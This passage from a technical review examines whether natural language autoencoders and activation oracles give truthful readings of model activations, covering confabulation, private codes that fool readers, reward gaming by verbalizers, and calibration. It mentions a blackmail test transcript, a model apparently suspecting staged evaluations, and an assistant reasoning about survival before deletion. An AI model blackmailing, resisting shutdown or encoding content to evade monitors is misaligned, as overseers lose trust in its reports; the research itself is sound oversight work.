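The reconstructor receives only the description. If it reconstructs activations much better than predicting the mean would, the descriptions must carry information that distinguishes one activation from another. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the squared-error reward gives a lower bound on the amount of this information.

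The information is also useful to readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation from the context. Scores on all five rose with FVE, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 percent. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tasks are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs provide something the text does not.

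A verbalizer and a reconstructor could also score well by developing a code that people can't read. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or summarizing each description in two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but these changes also delete content.

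*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score in this table is the similarity between original and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
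| Mask function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score therefore depends mostly on meaning, not on exact wording.

However, an FVE of zero, which is the score for always predicting the mean activation, is an easy baseline to beat. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. A verbalizer could therefore achieve much of a respectable FVE by only quoting the last few words. A text-only reconstructor would be a more informative baseline than the mean activation.

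FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different target models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

### High scores from false descriptions

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows that a high FVE does little to guarantee that an NLA's descriptions are true. The experimenters trained two NLAs with the same code, changing only the summaries used in the supervised start. For one NLA, Claude wrote its usual guesses about what a model would be attending to. For the other, Claude was told to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and judged whether each was plausible, meaning true of the passage.

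| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA eventually reached almost the same FVE as the first, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the first NLA's claims less accurate, even though its reconstructions improved.

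Training did remove merely useless content. In another run, the experimenters had Claude end every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer stopped writing this sentence within the first 12 percent of reinforcement learning, presumably because descriptions had a length limit and the sentence did not help the reconstructor.

There are two likely reasons why false descriptions worked so well. The few true details in them may have accounted for most of the score. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained on summaries of the final token alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to use, so they carried information despite being false.

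These were small NLAs for an older model. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA made plausible claims much more often, but its FVE was only 0.61 on the same kind of comparison. This result also suggests that the truth of an NLA's claims and the quality of its reconstructions can vary separately.

### Changing one claim at a time

To find out which claims a reconstruction depends on, Dingeto changed them individually. A language model replaced one specific claim in a description with a false alternative, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited text. If the score dropped by more than a set threshold, the claim counted as grounded. For a description $z$ and a version $z_{\neg c}$ in which only claim $c$ has changed, the drop is:

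$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

Of 1,517 claims from the released Qwen NLA, 4.2 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 percent (about 32 claims) at 0.05, and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

The edits have to be precise. Only 68 percent of one language model's edits were valid, mostly because it also rewrote nearby text, and these errors made grounding look about seven times as common. Dingeto used a different model, and 99 percent of its edits were valid.

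About 2 percent is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual claims. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related method recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. Redundancy could also hide grounding, because if three phrases in a description point to the same king, changing one may barely affect the reconstruction. But the finding fits separate evidence from probes, which recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as well as the general topic. The activations apparently held few of the specifics, and the verbalizer filled in the rest.

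Training the verbalizer with a direct reward for grounded claims raised the reward, but an independent audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that changed what the reward counted.

### False claims that the reconstruction depends on

Grounded claims can still be false. To measure how often this happens, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from templates, so that he knew exactly what each story contained. Each story has a name, a place and an object, then a fixed sentence, then an activity and an ending. He recorded the activation at the fixed sentence, so it can't contain the activity or the ending.

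In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, later juggles, and finds a bead. The NLA's description put her at a market with a mirror and had her paint and find a shell. Its reconstruction score was 0.94. Crossing grounding with truth, at a threshold of 0.05, sorts the five claims like this:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | None | "market" (drop of 0.10), "mirror" (0.11), "paint" (0.14) |
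| Not grounded | "Mia" (0.01) | "shell" (0.00) |

Users of an NLA hope for claims in the top left. Claims in the bottom left happen to be right, but the reconstruction score is no evidence for them. The bottom right contains inventions that don't lower the score, and the top right contains false wording that the reconstructor relies on. "Paint" is the strangest case, because the activation could not have contained any activity. The verbalizer apparently used the word to convey something else.

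All five standard training runs, three on the story template and two on a marketplace template, produced such false but grounded wording. Dingeto calls this wording a private code when only the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer can use it. To test for this, he substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

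Paraphrasing would probably not have revealed these codes. Translation into French changes "market" to "marché", but a reconstructor that has learned to treat markets as forests could still do so. The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are good evidence against codes that depend on word order or unusual phrasing, but not against false statements that consistently stand for something else to the reconstructor.

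*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that this problem affects every reconstruction score. Suppose a verbalizer always swapped "honest" and "deceptive", and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The scores would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them. A reconstruction score measures how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from the verbalizer's description, but an auditor also needs the words in that description to have their ordinary meanings.

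The proof shows that private conventions are possible, but not that they are common. Dingeto's templates may encourage them, since each part of a story has at most 20 possible words. *On the Monitorability* tested for them in released NLAs by replacing the reconstructor with one from another NLA family. For Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement used the descriptions to recognize true accounts of a conversation about as well as the original did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on one version of the task, which suggests some private conventions. An NLA's developers could easily run this check and report the result alongside FVE.

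### Training the target model to keep content readable

Dingeto's own remedy changes the target model instead of the NLA. During training, small linear classifiers read a hidden layer and predict chosen facts about the text, such as the place in a story. Their error is added to the ordinary language-modeling loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly training favors readable activations. The method, RECAP, worked almost perfectly on the template stories. New NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly, the reconstructions depended on those facts, and no codes appeared. For the story about Mia, the description now had the right name, place and object, and changing any of them lowered the score by about 0.33.

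RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, where the chosen facts were which of 64 common words had appeared recently. Of the words that a new verbalizer named, 44 percent were correct, compared with 6 percent for a model trained without RECAP. However, 78 percent of the named words were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, so many false words still affected the reconstruction. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80 percent of the time, which shows that the information was in the activations but the verbalizer failed to express much of it.

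RECAP also has to be part of the target's training, so it can't be used to audit an existing model. Most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. It covers only facts chosen in advance, and Dingeto found that changing the relevant activations barely affected the model's behavior. A model's suspicion that it is being tested would be hard to include, since nobody has correct labels for it.

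### Useful descriptions with more unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues assessed three qualities separately that people might expect a good reconstruction score to reflect: how much a reader can learn from a description, whether its claims agree with the source text, and how well it is written. They used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge all three but gave it different material for each.

In the usefulness test, the judge saw only the description and answered questions with known answers. It had to identify properties of the source text (such as topic or tense), pick the true continuation from ten options, and predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

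To assess source support, the judge received the source text and the description, and split the description into separate claims. It labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and had to quote the source for the first two labels. It did not count predictions about later text or claims about the target's hidden processing. To assess writing quality, the judge received only the description and marked unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

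One source gave the real name behind a stage name, but the Qwen NLA gave three different names, all wrong. The support check flagged the invented names, and the writing check flagged the contradiction among them.

The table shows the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

| Target model | Text properties identified (%) | Continuation identified (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
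|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

A reader can therefore learn a lot from descriptions even when at least three-quarters of their checkable claims have no support in the text. For example, a description that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still identifies the subject.

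Topic alone could answer many of the questions, so Lek and colleagues also built 658 pairs of similar sources that require different answers. With "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, the judge has to decide who lent the book. They compared the probability the judge gave to the correct answer $y$ after reading the right description with its probability after reading the description of the other source:

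$$\text{separation} = \log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{other}})}$$

A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores 0. During training, the average separation rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the descriptions became more specific in a useful way.

Most of the increase came from the other source's description pushing the judge toward the wrong answer. This is partly because the score is logarithmic. With two options, the right description can raise the score by at most 0.69 nats over guessing, while the wrong one can lower it without limit. The right description's contribution grew from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats. If the judge's baseline is 50 percent, the typical probability it gave the right answer rose from about 60–67 percent to 68–82 percent.

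*On the Monitorability* used a harder test, in which the judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among versions with one or two altered claims. Given the NLA's description, the judge closed only 12 percent of the gap between the no-evidence baseline and a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Given the transcript, it closed 92 to 100 percent. The descriptions are more useful for telling two similar sources apart than for finding a small error in an account of one source.

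Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B to track unsupported claims and writing defects during training. They combined the two into one index, with each measured relative to its level after supervised training. The index rose along with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. FVE can therefore improve while the descriptions become less reliable. The correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

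Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead found that writing quality fell in their Claude NLAs but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The target models, judges and definitions all differed, so each result could be right for its own NLAs. Training on reconstruction did not make claims more truthful in either case.

### Information that squared error ignores

Besides leaving truth out of account, the standard score can also miss information. Lek and colleagues explain this with four possible activations of length 1, pointing right, left, up and down, all equally likely. The reconstructor must also output a vector $u$ of length 1. For an activation $H$ and a description $z$, its lowest possible average error is:

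$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[H \mid z] \rVert$$

The average error depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the description. Without a description, the four directions cancel out, so the mean is zero and the average error is 2. Suppose the description identifies the activation as horizontal. Right and left still cancel out. If the reconstructor guesses that the activation points right, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which again averages 2. The score therefore doesn't improve, even though the description supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the activation.

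The same information is useful in a different task, where the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), which points right, but noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), about as close to up as to right. With a typical noise level of 0.6 in each coordinate, the best estimate without a description is roughly (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. Knowing that the activation is horizontal rules out "up" and moves the estimate to about (0.91, 0), which cuts the error to 0.008.

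The example shows that an informative description can get the same score as an empty one, even with the best possible reconstructor. But real descriptions will rarely leave the mean exactly unchanged, and Lek and colleagues don't measure how much information the standard reward misses in practice.

### Flow-NLA

Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues built on this idea, trains the reconstructor to remove noise with the help of the description. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description $z$ makes this easier across a wide range of noise levels:

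$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\, d\lambda$$

Here $x_\lambda$ is the noisy version of activation $h$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of that noise, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. A range of noise levels is necessary because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation, while pure noise reduces the task to predicting the mean again. In the four-direction example, this reward favors the horizontal description by about 0.69 nats, which equals the one bit of information the description supplies.

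The table compares standard NLAs with Flow-NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same targets.

| Target and method | Text properties identified (%) | Target's response predicted (score out of 100) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
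| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, but most of its claims still lacked support. There was little overall loss of usefulness, though predictions of the target's response got worse for two of the three models.

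Why it helps is less clear. The new reward measures information more completely, but it has no term for truth, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. The proof about swapped words also applies to it. Among other differences in training, Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the standard method used the latest one. This steadier reward might account for part of the improvement. Running the standard method with the same averaging would test that.

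### When longer training makes auditing worse

The NLA that reconstructs activations best may not be the best for auditing, which matters if developers use FVE to decide when to stop training. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, after early gains, the NLAs became worse at identifying a book's period and less likely to name a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula, that the target might have used to solve a math problem without writing out its reasoning. Meanwhile, the reconstruction reward improved, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts. These results are averages over four NLA designs with three training seeds each.

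Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the lost details contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces them with content that contributes more. The scores for the author's age and the influence of a hint stayed flat. The choice of training length should therefore depend on what the auditor is looking for.

Adding truth to the reward can reduce false claims but make descriptions vague. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, an announcement about a Korean language program was described as an "academic event" with "language or cultural participation". Applying the penalty only for a final 50 rounds made claims more accurate with much less vagueness. A lower rate of false claims is therefore an improvement only if the descriptions stay informative, which is why Lek and colleagues' separate measures are useful.

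### Identifying an activation without explaining it

All these checks compare descriptions with the source text, but an auditor usually wants to know what an activation does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't show this even in principle. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies the activation by linking it to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry", and the second explains its role by claiming that the model has chosen to break bad news gently.

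If the first part of the explanation is enough for the reconstructor, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. If the second part does improve the score, it does so by moving the rebuilt vector closer to the original, and a false explanation that moved it equally close would improve the score just as much. To find out whether the model is trying to be gentle, researchers would have to change the activation and see what the model does.

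When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text also hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, and that true claims help more because they tend to be closest to the text. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment did not test any explanation of what the model was doing.

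Their argument about what the score can establish alone is convincing, but it doesn't make explanatory claims worthless. A verbalizer might well learn to describe an activation's role correctly because such descriptions happen to reconstruct well, though we can't tell from the score when this has happened.

For the blackmail transcript, Dingeto's method could directly test how strongly the score supports the NLA's description. Researchers could replace the claim that the model feels manipulated by a constructed scenario with the claim that the scenario's text looks staged, then rebuild the activation from each version. If the scores are about equal, reconstruction gives no reason to prefer the original claim. If the original scores higher, even with an independent reconstructor, its wording carries something the replacement lacks, but that could be tone or topic rather than a belief.

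## Detecting confabulated claims when no answer key exists

An auditor can expect part of an NLA description to be false and usually can't look up which part, but some kinds of claim are more reliable than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on passages resembling language model training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims from each description, rated their specificity and judged them against the passage. Claims about a passage's theme, such as that it concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims about details, such as supposed quotations. Most false claims were still related to the passage. Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim, so the comparison is approximate.

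NLAs for open models have done badly on specifics. Lek and colleagues found that most of the checkable claims these NLAs made were unsupported. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post about a home-trained NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, reports that about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations the NLA produced were unsupported, although training had more than doubled its FVE, from 0.185 to 0.413.

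### Why these rates may not apply to claims about thinking

All these rates are for claims about the input text. An auditor wants to know about claims that can't be checked against that text, such as the claim that Opus 4.6 felt manipulated by a constructed scenario.

Claims about a passage's theme are probably safer than claims about its details because an activation preserves the gist better. This is no reason to trust broad claims about the model's thinking. "The model is suspicious" is as general as "the passage is about Korean history", but the gist of the blackmail transcript doesn't settle whether the model is suspicious.

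The two kinds of claim also have different origins. When Claude wrote the summaries for the supervised start, it based the claims about the text on text it could read, but it guessed at the claims about thinking, and nobody checked those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for these summaries is deliberately leading. The verbalizer learned to write both kinds of claim in the same confident style.

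The text check can also be too strict. A model processing a passage about the Joseon dynasty might well represent a chronicle that the passage doesn't name. A description saying that the passage mentions the chronicle would be false about the text but partly right about the activation.

Researchers have tested most of the detectors below on claims about text or on planted words, so any estimate of how well they work on claims about suspicion rests largely on judgment.

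### Repetition across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage. For each claim in the final token's description, they counted how many of the nine earlier descriptions made the same claim. True claims recurred more often than false ones, so they give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens.

Requiring a claim to recur across descriptions fails when something true is present at only a few positions. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions named a model's secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. If mentions at different positions were independent, a rule that required the word in at least five of nine earlier descriptions would keep it at most about 7 percent of the time. Bazzani and Mossing found the secret word mostly at the single token that opens the assistant's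 turn.

Neighboring activations also share most of their context, so a mistaken inference from that context can recur as easily as a correct one. In the blackmail transcript, for example, every token follows the same implausible emails.

Anthropic's practice is not entirely consistent on this point. In the rigged calculator case, a strict repetition rule would have thrown out the NLA's mention of deception, which appeared only at the answer. The researchers instead took its absence at earlier tokens as a sign that the model had not planned to deceive. They also accept a single positive description when measuring test awareness. That is reasonable when the aim is to miss as little as possible, but the flagged descriptions haven't passed the test the researchers recommend for individual claims.

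### Deleting a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in a deletion test that removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. The test is less useful for judging one claim in one description, because the results for individual transcripts were noisy. They call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

Dingeto's version replaces the claim with a false alternative instead of deleting it, which preserves the description's length and structure. He also made edits that should carry no information and used their effect as a noise floor to judge how large a drop is meaningful. An auditor with one suspicious claim could make about twenty harmless edits to the description and check whether replacing the claim causes a clearly larger drop than those edits do.

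The size of the drop doesn't establish whether the claim is true or false. Even a drop that stands out may occur because the wording is a private code.

### Agreement between repeated samples

Sampling the same activation several times takes less compute than reading many tokens, and it works with any explainer. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle for a model's secret word ten times per case and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but kept only 19.4 percent of the cases.

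The filter would keep 194 of 1,000 answers, about 183 of them right. Without it, the auditor would have about 466 right answers mixed with 534 wrong ones, so the filter loses roughly 280 right answers. That loss may be acceptable to an auditor who is about to accuse a model of hiding something but too large for one who is looking for leads.

Filtering by agreement can't detect a default answer. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept answering "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369. If an answer is just as common with activations from unrelated inputs, agreement on it isn't evidence that it is correct.

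### What calibration means

An auditor could ask for a confidence score instead of accepting or rejecting each answer. These scores are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time.

Suppose an oracle answers 200 questions. It gives half of its answers a confidence of 90 percent, and 60 of those 100 are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 30 percent, and 30 of those are right. The expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

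$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert = \frac{100}{200}\,\lvert 0.6 - 0.9\rvert + \frac{100}{200}\,\lvert 0.3 - 0.3\rvert = 0.15$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

A confidence score can have a low calibration error without being useful. The oracle got 90 of 200 answers right, so a confidence of 45 percent on every answer would have given it a calibration error of zero. But the auditor could not have used those scores to decide which answers to believe. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.65 for the original scores and 0.5, the same as random guessing, for the constant scores.

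### Five confidence scores for oracles

Torrielli and colleagues used their secret-word experiment to compare five ways of getting a confidence score from an activation oracle, with 6,000 samples for each method on each of the four oracles.

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of its answer |
| Agreement | Sample 20 answers and take the share that gave the most common one |
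| Stated number | Ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Confidence labels | Offer five labels from "very low" to "very high" and read off the probability of "very high" |
| Fixed list | Score all 20 candidate words as answers and convert the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 |

Each cell below gives the calibration error, where lower is better, followed by the AUROC, where higher is better.

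| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Stated number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Confidence labels | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
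| Fixed list | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

Scoring a fixed list of possible answers separated right from wrong answers best on all four oracles, although another method had a lower calibration error on each of them. On every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were correct. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the advantage to the list excluding generic words such as "secret", which in free text take up probability that would otherwise go to the right answer.

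The confidence scores that the oracles stated were useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. The same question produced a useful signal when the researchers read the probabilities of the five confidence labels. The most likely label was nearly always "very high", but its probability was larger when the answer was right. The oracles apparently encode some information about their own reliability but also have a chat model's tendency to express high confidence.

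For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend checking whether sampled answers agree. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, differed between oracles, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it. About ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty. A word's absence from the samples is only weak evidence that it is absent from the activations. When none of the 20 sampled answers named the secret word, the fixed list still identified it about a quarter of the time.

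With labelled cases, researchers can also rescale a poorly calibrated score. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, fitting a correction to the answer probability on a random half of the samples cut the error on the other half from 0.258 to 0.018. When they fitted the correction on ten secret words and tested it on ten others, the error fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. The second result is more relevant to an audit, where the secret is always new. Researchers don't have even ten labelled cases for whether a model suspects it is being tested.

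All four oracles shared one training recipe, and every answer was a single word. Nobody has shown that the ranking of the methods holds for whole sentences about a model's beliefs.

A fixed list of answers can mislead because the probabilities sum to 1 even if the truth isn't on the list, so the oracle can assign a high probability to the least bad of twenty wrong answers. For a claim about suspicion, the natural list is the claim and its negation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a system, StateWitness, that scores questions about deception by the margin between two forced choices. Because some oracles favor "No" whatever the question, the margin for the blackmail transcript is informative only when compared with the margins for other transcripts.

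### An independent probe

A probe can't invent a sentence, so it makes different errors from a language model. In Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M, a verbalizer named words it claimed had appeared in the recent text, and a separately trained probe scored each word from the same activation. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 82 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the time for a copy of the model trained with RECAP, which keeps chosen content readable.

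The probe needs labelled examples of exactly the property in question. These are easy to get for words in a text but hard to get for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so researchers have to use a stand-in, such as prompts with an explicit statement that the model is being tested. A probe trained on the wrong stand-in would seem to confirm the explainer's mistake, as Devbunova's exam-format detector would have done for a verbalizer that calls every exam question an evaluation.

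Probes can also stop working when the target model is trained further. When Dingeto continued training a target model, its old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, although the activations still contained the information. He restored the probes by fitting a linear map with an offset between the old and new activations on the same text, which required no labels. An auditor should therefore recheck a probe on each new version of the model.

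### Asking about things that are absent

Another check is to ask about something that isn't there and see whether the explainer reports it. In Jakkli and colleagues' test with complete and incomplete math problems, the oracle reported missing information in 59 percent of the complete cases and at nearly the same rate in the incomplete ones. Its reports of missing information, however plausible they sound, are therefore almost no evidence that anything is missing.

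The judge that reads the explainer's output needs the same test. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether an explainer's texts named a hidden concept. They then asked the same judge about a concept from a different item, and subtracted the second rate of "yes" answers from the first. This removes the credit that comes from the judge being lenient.

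NLAs take no questions, but auditors can count how often an NLA makes a claim about transcripts where it ought to be false.

How much this test shows depends largely on which absent thing it uses. An explainer that never reports a recipe in the blackmail transcript has passed a very easy test. A harder one is to ask whether Kyle has already been warned when no email says so. The target model might still represent him as warned, so absence from the text doesn't guarantee absence from the activation. For claims that the model suspects a test, the best comparison is again a transcript that looks staged but gives the model no reason for suspicion.

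### Vague readings

An explainer can avoid confabulation by giving vague answers. Jakkli and colleagues collected 77 answers from an oracle about problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and a judge classified about half of them as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is working through a calculation" is true of nearly any solution, so an auditor learns nothing from it about the particular solution being examined.

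Vague claims do well on several of the checks above because they recur at every token, repeated samples agree on them, and the text rarely contradicts them. Reducing vagueness can also make confabulation appear worse. Bauer and colleagues found that their new training data initially made the hallucination problem look worse, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could mark as wrong.

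A simple safeguard is to ask what would be different if the claim were false. Another is to give a reader the claim and several transcripts and see whether the reader can pick out the right one. In a safety evaluation, "The model thinks Kyle's emails were planted" would fit few transcripts and is worth checking further, whereas "The model is reasoning about a safety topic" would fit them all.

### Training against false claims

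Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove confabulations through the reward. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the text before the activation and four continuations sampled from the target model. It scored the accuracy of each description from 1 to 9, and the score $s$ changed the reward $r$ as follows:

$$r' = r + \beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

The weight $\beta$ was 0.0213, which made the judge responsible for about half of the variation in reward.

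When the supervision continued throughout training, the descriptions became hedged. In one example, the source was a music listing tagged "indie, folk, psychedelic". The ordinary NLA described a do-it-yourself indie music blog in Washington, and the supervised one described a "music listing involving release or artist context". The first description includes an invented city, but the second contains almost no information. The judge's instructions may have contributed, because they gave vague statements almost no credit but also favored a short description without errors over a rich one with some.

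When Bazzani and Mossing applied the judge for just the final 50 rounds, a vagueness rating rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6, but the NLA got worse at reporting injected concepts.

For auditors, the most important line in the judge's instructions is the one telling it to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The training therefore gives no direct reason to expect claims about the model's suspicion to improve. It could even make them harder to judge, since more accurate details about the text would make them seem more credible. More generally, training against any check can teach an explainer or its target to pass the check without making the readings more accurate.

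### Explainers whose output the target model can test

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid descriptions altogether. Their maximally activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction in the activation space of Qwen3.6-27B and writes a passage of text that should produce that direction in the model. The software then runs the target on the passage and computes:

$$s(v,x) = \max_t\, \cos\bigl(v,\, h_t(x)\bigr)$$

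Here $v$ is the direction, $x$ is the passage and $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$. The score is the highest cosine similarity at any token. It is the training reward, and anyone with access to the target can recompute it later. It requires no labels and no reconstructor that could develop a private code with the writer.

On 400 activations from new texts, a single MAEM passage had an average similarity of 0.80 after the researchers subtracted the mean activation. The best of 64 passages averaged 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a corpus of ten million tokens. In another test, a judge read eight passages for each of 334 steering vectors and picked the vector's concept from ten options. The judge was right for 95.8 percent of the vectors, about the same as with NLA descriptions (92.8 percent), and for none when given passages for the wrong vector.

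The recomputed score shows that the passage puts the target into a similar state, but not which aspect of the passage is responsible. The examples also tend to resemble one another, which makes it easy to read too narrow a meaning into them. When a language model wrote descriptions of SAE features from MAEM passages, the descriptions matched only 38 percent of other texts that activated the feature, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on corpus examples. For 6.5 percent of features, none of 64 attempts activated the feature. When a passage hinted at a concept without naming it, MAEMs named the concept 28 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for NLAs.

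De Schamphelaere and colleagues give an example from a scenario much like the blackmail test, in which emails reveal that an AI assistant called Alex will be wiped at 5 pm. From the activation at a colon in a timestamp, the MAEM wrote about "the threat of imminent deletion in order to survive". Running the target on this text can confirm that it produces an activation like the original. But the emails had already announced the wipe, so a match doesn't show that the target wanted to survive. In a separate experiment, the MAEM named a topic in 57 percent of cases when the prompt told the target merely to mention it, and in 24 percent when the prompt said to focus on it. The researchers suggest that the MAEM may read what the prompt makes prominent.

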